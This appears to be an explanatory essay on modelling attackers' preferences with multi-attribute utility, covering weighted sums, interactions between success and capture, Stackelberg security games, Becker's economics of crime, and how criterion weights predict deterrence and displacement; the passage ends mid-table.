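# Modelling an adversary who wants to succeed and to avoid capture: multi-attribute utility and criterion weights

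## The defender's prediction problem and the weighted-sum model

Adversary preference modelling applies decision analysis, which breaks a hard choice down into options, probabilities and preferences. A defender, such as an airport police force or a shop owner, writes down what a likely attacker cares about and how much, works out which option would serve the attacker best, and predicts that he will choose it. Much of the literature concerns terrorism and dates from after the attacks of September 2001, but the mathematics is not specific to terrorists.

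The prediction matters because the defender commits money to guards, locks and cameras first, and the attacker looks at them before he chooses. Zhuang and Bier (2007) cite the 9/11 Commission Report's observation that terrorists respond to the strategies they see a potential victim using. Protecting one building against bombers can therefore send them to another, whereas bracing a building against earthquakes doesn't change the odds of an earthquake elsewhere. Bier (2005) modelled this effect in *Choosing What to Protect* and found that a site can be "too secure". Past some point, more protection there shifts so much risk onto other sites that the defender would do better to waste the money than to spend it on that site.

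### Expected utility

A utility is a number representing how much someone wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an attack has a 60% chance of success, and success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, the attack's expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Whether the attacker goes ahead depends on how he scores staying at home. If he would be indifferent between staying at home and a fair coin toss between success and failure, staying at home scores 0.5, and he attacks. If he would require at least a 70% chance of success to attack, it scores 0.7, and he stays at home. The scores record which gambles he would accept and need not measure pleasure or any other mental state. Keeney (1975) notes in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, a short survey of the theory, that the rule of choosing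 the option with the highest expected utility follows directly from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for consistent choice among gambles.

### Adding up several attributes

"Failure" in that example covers some very different evenings. One attacker fails and walks home; another fails and goes to prison. To tell them apart, the analyst splits the outcome into attributes (also called criteria), each of them one separate thing the attacker cares about, with a scale for measuring it. Every attribute gets a single-attribute utility *u*, which runs from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. The additive utility of an outcome with *m* attributes is then a weighted sum:

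U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₘuₘ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ = 1.

The criterion weights *w* scale the attributes against one another, given the range over which each attribute varies. Because the weights sum to 1, an outcome that is worst on every attribute scores 0 and one that is best on every attribute scores 1. Eisenführ, Weber and Langer (2010) call the weighted sum the simplest and most important way to combine several objectives, but add that it is valid only if the attributes meet certain independence conditions. For instance, if success is worth more to an adversary who avoids capture, a plain sum leaves out an interaction term.

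In this example, whose numbers are invented, a thief wants to steal enough to pay off a debt. He can raid a jeweller's shop on a busy street or the same company's warehouse out of town, and either would yield enough. An accomplice drives off with the goods, so the debt gets paid even if the police catch the thief. The thief puts a weight of 0.5 on success, 0.3 on staying free and 0.2 on cost. Success and staying free are each scored 0 or 1, so the expected score on each is its probability.

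| Thief's option | Chance of success | Chance of staying free | Cost score (1 = free of charge) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid the shop | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| Raid the warehouse | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The figure for the shop, for example, is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.56. The thief should choose the warehouse, but a company that considered only his chance of success would expect him at the shop.

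### The defender commits first

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and makes his best reply. In security, the defender leads and the attacker follows. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems built on this idea: ARMOR, which schedules police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS, which assigns armed marshals to flights for the US Federal Air Marshals Service. The defender usually commits to a set of probabilities, so the attacker may learn how often the police patrol a terminal but can't learn where the dogs will be on a given day.

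The company in the example can use the same method. Suppose it has one guard. If the thief meets the guard at the shop, his chance of success falls to 0.4 and his chance of staying free to 0.1, which lowers the raid's expected utility from 0.56 to 0.35. At the warehouse, the chances fall to 0.3 and 0.5, and the expected utility falls from 0.59 to 0.40. The company loses 10 from a successful raid on the shop and 4 from one on the warehouse, in any unit it chooses.

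With no guard, the thief raids the warehouse and the company's expected loss is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Posting the guard at the warehouse every night raises the expected loss to 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the thief switches to the shop. Posting the guard at the shop every night leaves the expected loss at 2, because the thief still raids the warehouse. If the guard instead spends 60% of nights at the warehouse and 40% at the shop, in an unpredictable order, the thief stays at home, because either raid is worth 0.476 to him and staying at home is worth 0.50.

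The company could find that 60/40 split only because it knew the thief's utilities. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that in a Stackelberg game the defender has to know the attacker's utility function to work out her best commitment, while the attacker needs to know only what she has committed to. They also concede that some attackers don't watch the defender before acting, because watching is costly or because the officers are under cover. A simultaneous game may then fit better, although they prove that in a large class of security games the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game.

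### Why analysts gave up the zero-sum assumption

The defender can avoid having to work out what the attacker wants by assuming that the game is zero-sum, meaning that the attacker gains exactly what she loses. She can then infer his utilities from her own losses, which she knows. The assumption also makes the mathematics easier, because the main ways of solving a two-player game all give the same answer when the game is zero-sum.

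Early models of adaptive adversaries made this assumption, which John and Rosoff (2014) call an oversimplification in *Validation of Proxy Random Utility Models for Adaptive Adversaries*. They observe that defenders who make it also tend to assume that the attacker shares their beliefs about what each attack would do. In their view, neither assumption is usually even a good approximation. Bier objects to Major's earlier terrorism model, arguing that a target's value to an attacker depends not only on the damage but also on propaganda value, the cost and difficulty of the attack, and factors the defender may not even understand. The Statue of Liberty, for example, may attract terrorists out of all proportion to the deaths and financial losses its destruction would cause.

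An attacker's freedom also doesn't fit the assumption that one side's loss is the other's gain. Ten years in prison are a large loss to a thief, but the company he robbed gains nothing comparable. The company doesn't receive the money he spends on tools and a van either.

In the example, a company that assumed the thief wanted only to hurt it would rank the raids by expected damage: 7 at the shop without the guard, 4 at the shop with the guard, and 2 at the warehouse. It would post the guard at the shop every night. The actual thief would go to the warehouse, and the company would lose 2 on average when it could have lost nothing.

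The zero-sum plan, which always keeps the guard at the shop, guarantees an expected loss of at most 4, whatever the raider wants. Under the 60/40 plan, a raider who only wants to do damage would attack the shop and succeed with probability 0.58, for an expected loss of 5.8. So a defender who models the attacker's own preferences does better than one who assumes a zero-sum game if she has them roughly right, but she can do worse if she has them wrong. Korzhyk and colleagues nonetheless report that the security games in actual use are not zero-sum.

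### From the willing client to the absent adversary

The theory behind the weighted sum was designed to help confused decision makers with several conflicting aims, not to model enemies. Keeney and Raiffa set it out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, the standard reference since 1976, as an alternative to the usual approach of maximising a single aim such as money. Their method relies on long, patient questioning. Keeney describes using it with the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts, who had to weigh the risk of running short against the waste of blood that passed its legal limit of 21 days. She was interested and enthusiastic, and the questioning went smoothly. Even with willing clients, he considered measuring preferences the weakest part of the procedure.

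In *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002) applied the method to terrorist groups, whose members would never agree to such an interview. Writing as US analysts, they scored each kind of attack from 1 to 10 for its symbolism, its destructiveness and the political instability it would cause, as a given group might see them. They added the three scores with equal weights and multiplied the total by the chance of success that the group would expect. A version in an appendix has an explicit weight: *k* times the symbolism of the attack plus (1 − *k*) times the logarithm of the number of deaths. They state repeatedly that all the numbers are fictitious, and the paper's contribution is the structure of the model. Neither formula has a term for what happens to the attackers, so the first gives a failed attack a value of zero whether or not they are captured.

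To convert utilities to probabilities, Paté-Cornell and Guikema assumed that a group chooses each kind of attack in proportion to its expected utility. If a group has two possible attacks, with expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the first has a probability of 75%. They acknowledge that if they were certain of a group's preferences, they would expect it to choose the better option every time, and they treat spreading the probability across attacks as a partial allowance for their own uncertainty. This allowance is rough because a utility scale has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every score would leave the group's preferences unchanged but cut the first attack's probability from 75% to 57%.

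Paté-Cornell and Guikema's lasting idea was to use expected utility both to describe the terrorists and to advise the United States, with a separate list of attributes for each side. The American list included the cost of countermeasures, which the terrorists' list did not. Keeping the two sides separate changed the results. In their illustration, conventional explosives were the most probable weapon and nuclear weapons the least, but the ranking reversed once they included the size of the American losses.

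A defender can adopt expected utility as a standard for her own choices because she wants them to be consistent, but using it to predict an attacker's choices makes an empirical claim that may be false. Paté-Cornell and Guikema concede that real people break the axioms, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but they think a group with fairly steady aims and some attention to the odds comes close enough. The evidence that Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller collected in *In the Opponent's Shoes* (2015) gives them partial support. Terrorists take up riskier tactics only where those tactics are more effective, and they change targets quickly when security tightens at the first one. The review still concludes that terrorists are boundedly rational, somewhere between perfectly rational and irrational. An analyst can fit suicide attackers into the weighted sum by giving their cause a high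 weight and their own lives a low one.

Rosoff and John proposed a way to get the numbers in a 2009 workshop paper, "Decision analysis by proxy for the rational terrorist". According to Rosoff's later summary of that year's work in *Modeling Terrorist Beliefs and Motivations*, they drew up a tree of a terrorist leader's objectives and built a utility function over them with the help of proxy experts, people who know the adversary well and answer in his place. Because the experts are unsure, the uncertain parts of the function are probability distributions instead of single numbers, which makes it a random utility model. A defender can repeatedly draw weights from those distributions and count how often each attack has the highest utility. The counts give her probabilities that don't depend on where the zero of the utility scale is set.

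## Success and staying free as two attributes of one outcome

A weighted sum suited the thief who chose between the shop and the warehouse, because his accomplice made success worth as much to him whether or not he was caught. A thief who works alone may steal and bury the jewels, but he can't spend any of the proceeds if the police arrest him the next morning. To find out whether a weighted sum also describes this thief, an analyst has to score whole outcomes before splitting them into attributes.

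### Four outcomes and an interaction term

Leave cost aside for now. An attack succeeds or fails, and the attacker ends up caught or free, which makes four outcomes. The analyst fixes two of the scores, 0 for failing and getting caught and 1 for succeeding and staying free, and has to find the other two:

| | Caught | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails | 0 | kF |
| Attack succeeds | kS | 1 |

"Caught" means in police custody. A defender can detect an attack without catching anyone, so models that score the risk of detection do not measure the risk of being caught.

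The criterion weights for success (kS) and for staying free (kF) both come from questions about gambles, as the score for staying at home did. Suppose the attacker is indifferent between failing but staying free for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of success and freedom and a 40% chance of failure and prison. Then kF is 0.6. Replacing the certain outcome with succeeding but going to prison gives kS. Each weight is measured with the other attribute at its worst level.

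The chance that the attacker succeeds but gets caught is P(success) − P(success and free), and the chance that he fails but stays free is P(free) − P(success and free). Weighting the four scores by their probabilities and collecting terms gives

expected utility = kS × P(success) + kF × P(free) + (1 − kS − kF) × P(success and free).

The first two terms are a weighted sum, and the last is the interaction term. If 1 − kS − kF is positive, each attribute is worth more when the attacker also has the other. If it is negative, having either attribute partly makes up for lacking the other. If it is zero, the weights sum to 1 and the additive utility is exact.

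With only two levels on each attribute, four scores cover every outcome and the formula needs no further assumption. In real attacks, a thief can steal more or less and serve a longer or shorter sentence. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, proved that a formula of the same form still holds if each attribute is "utility independent" of the other, meaning that the attacker's preferences among gambles on the loot are the same whatever sentence he faces, and vice versa. The utility of any combination is then *a* + *b* + *k* × *a* × *b*, where *a* is the utility of the loot with the worst sentence, *b* is the utility of the sentence with no loot, and *k* = (1 − kS − kF) / (kS × kF). With kS = 0.5 and kF = 0.3, *k* is about 1.33. If half the loot with the worst sentence has utility 0.25, then half the loot with freedom has utility 0.25 + 0.3 + 1.33 × 0.25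 × 0.3 = 0.65.

With this result, an analyst has to assess only two single-attribute curves and a couple of extra outcomes instead of a whole surface. The result doesn't cover a thief who gets nothing from the loot while in prison. He is indifferent among all hauls there but prefers larger ones outside, so his preferences about loot depend on the sentence. For him kS is 0 and the formula for *k* divides by zero, but the four-outcome version still works.

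### A test with two coin tosses

The interaction term is zero exactly when the attacker is indifferent between two coin tosses. In the first, heads means he succeeds and stays free, and tails means he fails and goes to prison. In the second, heads means he succeeds but goes to prison, and tails means he fails but stays free. Both tosses give him a 50% chance of success and a 50% chance of freedom, so they differ only in how the results are paired. The first has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second has one of (kS + kF) / 2, so he is indifferent only if kS + kF = 1.

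In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, Fishburn (1965) defined independence among attributes using hypothetical gambles of this kind. He pointed out that most procedures for rating people and products on several criteria rely on independence, often implicitly. Where each attribute has many levels, the attacker has to be indifferent between the gambles for every pair of levels. If the analyst has already established that the attributes are utility independent of each other, indifference for one pair is enough.

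People find such questions hard to answer, but other questions can replace them. According to *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (1997), two simple trade-off judgments are enough to determine whether Keeney's product formula reduces to a sum, however many attributes there are.

People tend to fail the coin-toss test when it uses ordinary goods. Von Winterfeldt (1976), in *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*, asked subjects to compare even-chance gambles on petrol and ground beef. One gamble paid ten gallons of petrol and eight pounds of beef on heads and nothing on tails. Subjects systematically preferred gambles with more balanced results, even when each quantity of petrol or beef was equally likely in both gambles. In the terms used here, they behaved as if kS + kF were greater than 1. The effect persisted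 when he changed the instructions and the way subjects responded. He also found a bias towards whichever gamble a subject had earlier matched to a standard. No existing model explained this bias, and it makes any indifference judgment a little suspect.

An attacker with the same preference would want to be sure of either the loot or his freedom. But petrol and beef are each useful without the other, while loot may be useless in a cell. The experiment is therefore better evidence that additivity often fails than of which direction it fails in for a criminal.

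### Three attackers

The table applies the test to the thief with an accomplice and to three attackers for whom a weighted sum looks doubtful. The numbers are invented. The weights in the first row are the old 0.5 and 0.3, rescaled to sum to 1 because cost is no longer included.

| Attacker | kS | kF | 1 − kS − kF | All-or-nothing toss | Mixed toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with an accomplice | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
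| Thief who can enjoy the loot only if free | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Attacker indifferent to capture | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attacker who wants a public trial | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Suppose a lone thief has two plans. The first is to raid a warehouse where a guard is on duty half the time. If the guard is there, he catches the thief before anything is stolen, and if not, the thief takes everything and escapes. The second is to raid a shop that has jewels inside on half of all nights and runs a hidden camera only on those nights. If the jewels are there, the thief takes and hides them, and the police identify him from the film. If they aren't, he goes home with nothing.

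Each plan gives him a 50% chance of success and a 50% chance of staying free. At the warehouse, he either succeeds and stays free or fails and is caught, so the plan is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. At the shop, he never both succeeds and stays free, so the plan is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A weighted sum of the two probabilities is 0.5 for both plans, whatever weights the analyst picks, because it uses only the separate probabilities. If success and staying free were independent, the chance of both would be 0.25 and the plan would be worth 0.4.

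The company could therefore make a raid less attractive to this thief, without lowering his chance of getting the goods or his chance of staying free, by arranging to identify him on the same nights that he gets the goods. He could also stay at home. If that is as good to him as failing and staying free, it is worth 0.6, more than either plan.

So the analyst has to estimate how often success and freedom occur together, which is harder than estimating each alone, though a range is often enough. In the original example, the raid on the shop had a 0.7 chance of success and a 0.3 chance of freedom, so the chance of both is between 0 and 0.3, and the raid is worth between 0.18 and 0.30 to the lone thief. The original raid on the warehouse had chances of 0.5 and 0.8, so the chance of both is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the raid is worth between 0.60 and 0.68. He therefore prefers the warehouse to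 the shop however success and freedom are related. He also prefers it to staying at home, unless the chance of both is only 0.3, in which case the two are equal.

The overlap can shift an attack's expected utility by at most half the absolute value of 1 − kS − kF. The shift can be that large only when the chances of success and of staying free are both 50%. For the lone thief, the maximum shift is 0.2.

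The additive form still has a good record. *Methods Development for Optimal Defense against Adaptive Adversaries* (Wang, 2013), a dissertation on protecting targets from terrorists, cites work showing that it gives satisfactory results in many different circumstances. Von Winterfeldt reports that in experiments where outcomes were certain, weighted sums usually correlated above 0.8 with people's overall judgments, and often above 0.9. But he also describes Dawes and Corrigan's explanation, which is that a sum can approximate preferences that aren't additive, as long as people always want more of each attribute.

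A good fit can be misleading, as the lone thief's case shows. The best-fitting weighted sum has a correlation of 0.97 with his four scores, partly because it has three adjustable numbers for only four scores. But it gives his two plans the same value, 0.4.

An attacker who is indifferent to capture has kS = 1 and kF = 0, so the formula reduces to P(success). A weighted sum with all the weight on success describes him exactly. Putting more police on the getaway route doesn't affect his choice unless they also stop the attack.

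An attacker who wants a public trial would most like to succeed and get caught. That outcome scores 1.2, which looks odd on this scale. If he fails, he would rather be free, since a trial for a bungled attack would only embarrass him. The expected-utility formula covers him too, because it holds for any values of kS and kF, but he has no fixed preference about capture. It depends on whether the attack succeeds.

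Wang allows an attribute to have a negative weight, because experts may disagree about whether more of it attracts or deters an attacker. A negative weight on staying free would suit an attacker who wanted a trial whether or not he succeeded. This attacker wants a trial only if he has succeeded, and no single weight on staying free, positive or negative, can express that preference. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (Fishburn and Keeney, 1975) uses a looser form of independence, under which preferences on one attribute may reverse as another changes.

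It is often simpler to ask why he wants the trial. Phillips and Pohl (2018), in *The Deferral of Attacks*, an economic study of terrorist choice, include media attention and the law enforcement response among the outcomes that terrorists may care about. Suppose the analyst makes publicity a third attribute, with weights of 0.25 on success, 0.25 on staying free and 0.5 on publicity. A successful attack gets full publicity if a trial follows and a quarter of that if the attacker is never identified. A failed attack gets none. The weighted sums are 0.75 for succeeding and getting caught, 0.625 for succeeding and staying free, 0.25 for failing and staying free, and 0 for failing and getting caught. Dividing by 0.625 gives exactly the scores in the table. An interaction between two attributes can be a sign that the analyst has left out a third.

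### When failure and capture are the same event

In many models the mixed outcomes can't happen. The security games that Korzhyk and colleagues analysed give the attacker one payoff if a guard covers the target he picks and a higher one if no guard does. On the usual reading, a guard both stops the attack and catches the attacker. Then P(success), P(free) and P(success and free) are all the same number *p*, and the expected utility is

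kS × *p* + kF × *p* + (1 − kS − kF) × *p* = *p*.

Both weights, kS and kF, have dropped out. Among targets of equal value, the lone thief, the fanatic and the man who wants a trial all pick the one with the best chance of success, so a defender would learn nothing useful from estimating the weights.

An attacker's fear of prison can still matter if the targets differ in value. Suppose a large haul is worth 10 to a thief and a small one 5, and a guard covers the large one half the time and the small one a fifth of the time. Let *L* be his loss from failing and getting caught. The large haul is then worth 5 − 0.5*L* and the small one 4 − 0.2*L*. If *L* is 2, he goes for the large haul, by 4 to 3.6. If *L* is 5, he goes for the small one, by 3 to 2.5. But *L* covers everything he dislikes about that outcome, including prison, humiliation and wasted effort. We can infer *L* from his choices,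 but not how much of it comes from capture. Laboratory versions of the game have the same limitation.

### Becker's model: capture as a deduction from income

Economists usually handle capture without giving it an attribute of its own. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968 and founded the economics of crime, treated an offender as someone who compares the expected utility of an offence with what he could get by spending his time on something else. If *p* is the probability that the police catch and the courts convict him, the offence is worth

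*p* × U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × U(*Y*),

where *Y* is his income from the offence, U is his utility for income and *f* is the punishment expressed in money. *Y* includes "psychic" income such as excitement. For a prison sentence, *f* is the earnings he loses plus the value he places on the restrictions on his consumption and freedom, discounted over the years of the sentence. The same sentence therefore costs more to a man who could earn more outside.

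The offence always succeeds in this model, and capture only takes something away afterwards. Setting P(success) to 1 in the four-outcome formula leaves kS + (1 − kS) × P(free), so kF drops out. In 1973 Brown and Reynolds proposed a variant in which a convicted offender receives the penalty and has no gain, as when police catch an armoured car robber in the act. This variant reproduces the security game, where failure and capture are a single event.

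Mungan and Klick (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences*, model an offender whose attempt may fail and who may lose some fraction of his gain if the police catch him after he succeeds. An analyst can then calculate all four scores from sums of money. For example, a thief might value money in proportion to its amount, gain 40 from a completed theft, and face a penalty of 60 if caught, whether or not the theft succeeds. Failing and getting caught leaves him at −60, failing and staying free at 0, and succeeding and staying free at 40. If he succeeds, gets caught and keeps the loot, he ends at −20. On the scale from 0 to 1, kF is 0.6 and kS is 0.4, and the additive form is exact. If the police seize all the loot, kS falls to 0 and his scores match those of the lone thief in the earlier table.

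Mungan and Klick note that even a thief who keeps his loot must wait until he leaves prison to enjoy it. If the loot loses a fifth of its value to him with each year of waiting, a three-year sentence cuts that value from 40 to about 20, and kS is about 0.2.

Judges and criminologists have long held that offenders respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. Becker showed that in his model this could be true only of people who like risk, but forfeiture can make it true of a risk-neutral thief. Suppose that the thief's raid always succeeds and that he faces a 20% chance of capture. If he keeps the loot even when caught, the raid is worth 40 − 0.2 × 60 = 28, and raising either the chance of capture or the penalty by a tenth lowers that to 26.8. If the police seize the loot when they catch him, the raid is worth 20. Raising the penalty by a tenth then lowers that to 18.8,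 but raising the chance of capture by a tenth lowers it to 18. He responds more to certainty because success is worth less to him if he is caught, so a higher chance of capture also reduces the expected value of the loot.

According to Mungan and Klick, failed attempts have this effect only if the chance of stopping a crime rises with the chance of punishing it. They think this is likely, because similar spending goes into both.

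A money model can also produce an interaction of the opposite sign. Suppose the thief has savings of 60 and his utility is the square root of his final wealth, a standard way to represent a cautious person. If he keeps the loot when caught, kS is about 0.63 and kF about 0.77. These sum to 1.4, so he prefers the mixed toss, as von Winterfeldt's subjects did. In the money model, that preference comes entirely from his caution about money. But von Winterfeldt found that his subjects' preference for balanced gambles seemed unrelated to their attitude to risk on a single good, which makes it harder to justify deriving the interaction from a utility curve for income.

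### What a separate attribute adds and costs

Giving capture its own attribute is most useful when no sum of money would make up for it. Block and Heineke (1973), in *The Supply of Legal and Illegal Activity*, described a person of "absolute honesty", who won't steal however poor he is, and showed that his moral objection to theft has no monetary equivalent. Capture has no monetary equivalent for an attacker who would not trade his liberty for any sum, whether or not he would give it up for his cause. Block and Lind (1975), in *Crime and Punishment Reconsidered*, offered an alternative to the theory that money can always represent the effects of punishment. In another of their models, which Mungan and Klick describe, utility depends separately on wealth and on the length of the sentence. An offender can then be cautious about money but willing to gamble with years of his life, for instance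 because he gives little thought to the later ones.

Block and Heineke argued that the apparent simplicity of Becker's single scale, which uses one utility curve and a price for prison, is "more illusory than real". To find the sum that offsets a year in prison, the analyst has to know how the offender trades money against freedom at every level of each, which is the whole two-attribute utility function. An analyst who sets a price without knowing this is assuming the offender's trade-off. The objection is weaker for fines than for prison sentences, and weaker for professional thieves than for terrorists.

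The richer model gives weaker predictions. In *Economics of Criminal Behavior*, a survey of the field, Eide (1997) found that models which convert everything into money predict, under common assumptions, that more certain or more severe punishment reduces crime. When the non-monetary attributes enter separately, nearly every effect becomes ambiguous, and a heavier penalty may even increase crime.

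The ambiguity arises because those models predict how many hours a person will spend on crime. A heavier fine makes each hour of theft less rewarding but also leaves the thief poorer, so he may steal more to make up the difference. A defender predicting a single attack mostly avoids this problem. As long as the attacker would rather be free than caught, a longer sentence makes every plan with some risk of capture less attractive compared with staying at home. The longer sentence can still change which plan he prefers, and the defender needs the criterion weights to predict that change.

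## What a criterion weight means and how it changes the predicted attack

Criterion weights set the rate at which an attacker will trade one attribute for another. Suppose he has an additive utility function with a weight of 0.6 on success and 0.4 on staying free. Ten extra percentage points of success raise his expected utility by 0.06, and 15 extra points of capture risk lower it by the same amount, so he will accept up to 1.5 points of capture risk for each point of success. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls such a rate a value trade-off, meaning the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so weights of 3 and 2 would predict the same choices.

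People often call a weight the "importance" of an attribute, which is misleading because it leaves out the amounts being traded. If we know only that a gang cares more about success than about avoiding prison, we can't tell whether it would accept ten more points of capture risk for five more points of success. In *Measuring value tradeoffs*, Baron (2000) observes that people readily call health more important than money without paying much attention to how much of each is involved. He cites a survey about car safety devices in which people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, so the amount they would pay per unit of risk reduction fell by 60%.

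### Why a weight needs a range

Suppose a burglar gives success a weight of 0.6 and avoiding capture a weight of 0.4, and has two ways into a house. The quick way has a 0.9 chance of success and a 0.2 risk of capture, and the slow way has a 0.6 chance of success and no risk of capture. The quick way is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86 to him, and the slow way is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76. He therefore takes the quick way.

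Here staying free is scored from 0 for certain capture to 1 for no risk of capture. Many analysts instead score each attribute from the worst option available to the best. If no plan has a capture risk above 0.2, a risk of 0.2 scores 0. The new scale covers only a fifth of the old one, so moving from its bottom to its top is worth 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, against 0.6 for success. Dividing both numbers by their total, 0.68, gives weights of about 0.88 for success and 0.12 for staying free. The quick way now scores 0.79 and the slow way 0.65, so the burglar still prefers the quick way. An analyst who kept the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the new scale would get 0.54 and 0.76, and wrongly predict the slow way.

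Under the general rule for straight-line scales in Monat (2009), *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, the analyst multiplies each weight by the new range divided by the old one, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. People asked for weights rarely do anything like this. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range. Weights responded more when people made direct trade-offs or used swing weighting, in which they compare whole worst-to-best changes, but still not enough. According to Baron, Keeney has called this insensitivity "the most common critical mistake".

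Monat shows how the mistake can change a decision. A car buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style, but the three cars on his list differ in price by only $200. If each attribute is scored on a scale from the worst of the three cars to the best, the cheapest car, a Cavalier, wins easily, although it is no better than the others on anything else. Fully adjusting the weights for range cuts the weight on price to 0.18, and an Accord beats the Cavalier by 8.2 to 1.8. With a partial adjustment, about as large as Fischer measured for swing weighting, price has a weight of 0.51 and the Cavalier still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

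Monat's remedy is to fix the ends of each scale once, wide enough to cover anything the decision maker can imagine, and then ask how important each criterion is. He argues that people have stable weights which they are reluctant to change. The studies he reviews have conflicting results on this, and one concluded that people don't hold such global weights. For an attacker, the ends of the scales are already fixed, because probabilities of success and capture run from 0 to 1.

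Those fixed ends are especially useful to a defender, because her own measures change the range. Suppose she estimates a burglar's weights as 0.88 for success and 0.12 for avoiding capture when capture risks run from 0 to 0.2, and new cameras then raise the highest risk to 0.5. On the wider scale, the same preferences give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If she stretches the scale but keeps the old weights, her model implies a success weight of 0.79 over the full range from 0 to 1, when the true weight is 0.6. She will then underestimate how much the cameras deter him.

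### From a weight to a predicted attack

An attacker can choose between two plans or stay out. Plan A has a 0.8 chance of success and a 0.6 risk of capture. Plan B has a 0.5 chance of success and a 0.2 risk of capture. Staying out has no chance of success and no risk. He puts a weight of *w* on success and 1 − *w* on staying free, both over the full range from 0 to 1. The expected utilities are

- Plan A: 0.8*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.4 + 0.4*w*
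- Plan B: 0.5*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- Staying out: 1 − *w*

Plan B beats staying out when 0.7*w* > 0.2, that is, when *w* is above 2/7 (about 0.29). Plan A beats plan B when 0.7*w* > 0.4, that is, when *w* is above 4/7 (about 0.57).

| Weight on success (*w*) | Plan A | Plan B | Staying out | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.80 | Stay out |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.60 | Plan B |
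| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 | Plan B |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.30 | Plan A |

The comparison with staying out has a general form. An attack is worth *w* × P(success) + (1 − *w*) × (1 − P(capture)), and staying out is worth 1 − *w*. Subtracting one from the other shows that the attack is better when

*w* × P(success) > (1 − *w*) × P(capture).

The attacker goes ahead when his expected weighted gain in success exceeds his expected weighted loss in freedom. If these are his only criteria, he attacks when *w*, his weight on success, exceeds P(capture) / (P(success) + P(capture)). This threshold is 0.2/0.7 = 2/7 for plan B and 0.6/1.4 = 3/7 for plan A. If he also cares about cost, the gain must exceed the combined loss in freedom and cost. The thief with an accomplice had weights of 0.5 on success, 0.3 on freedom and 0.2 on cost. He raided the warehouse because he expected to gain 0.25 in success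 and lose only 0.16 in total, 0.06 in freedom and 0.10 in cost.

The lone thief can enjoy the loot only if he is free, so his rule uses the probability that he succeeds and stays free instead of the probability that he succeeds. His score for failing but staying free was 0.6. If not attacking has the same score, he attacks when 0.4 × P(success and free) exceeds 0.6 × P(capture).

The attacker chooses between two attacks by comparing only their differences. Plan A offers 0.3 more success than plan B but carries 0.4 more capture risk, so he chooses A when 0.3*w* exceeds 0.4(1 − *w*). An attacker with *w* = 0.5 would rather carry out plan A than stay out, but he chooses plan B whenever it is available.

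Some plans that look sensible are not the best choice at any weight. A plan with a 0.6 chance of success and a 0.45 risk of capture is more likely to succeed than B and less risky than A. But an attacker who chose between A and B by tossing a coin would have a 0.65 chance of success and a 0.4 risk of capture, which is better on both attributes. Whatever his weights, at least one of A and B is as good for him as the coin toss, and so better than the plan in between, which he therefore never picks. If a real attacker did pick it, the defender would know that either the additive utility or her estimate of the probabilities was wrong.

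Usually the defender has only a rough idea of *w*. If she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the probability of each choice is the length of its interval, which gives 2/7 that he stays out, 2/7 that he chooses B and 3/7 that he chooses A. Levine's *Estimating Conditional Probabilities of Terrorist Attacks* (2012) uses uncertainty about an adversary's trade-offs in this way to derive formulas for the probabilities of different attacks.

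These probabilities depend on the range used to score each attribute. Suppose the analyst scores success from 0 to 0.8 and capture risk from 0 to 0.6, the ranges these options span, and spreads the new weights evenly. The probability of plan A falls from 0.43 to 0.36, and the probability of staying out rises from 0.29 to 0.35. Spreading the weights evenly therefore makes a definite assumption about how the attacker trades success against capture risk, even if the analyst means it to express ignorance.

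### Deterrence and displacement

If the defender raises the capture risk of plan B from 0.2 to 0.5 and changes nothing else, plan B is worth 0.5 at every *w*. It then beats staying out only if *w* is above 1/2, but plan A beats it whenever *w* is above 1/4, so no attacker chooses B any more. Attackers with *w* below 3/7 stay out and the rest choose A.

| Weight on success | Before | After | Effect |
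|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/7 | Stay out | Stay out | None |
| 2/7 to 3/7 | Plan B | Stay out | Deterrence |
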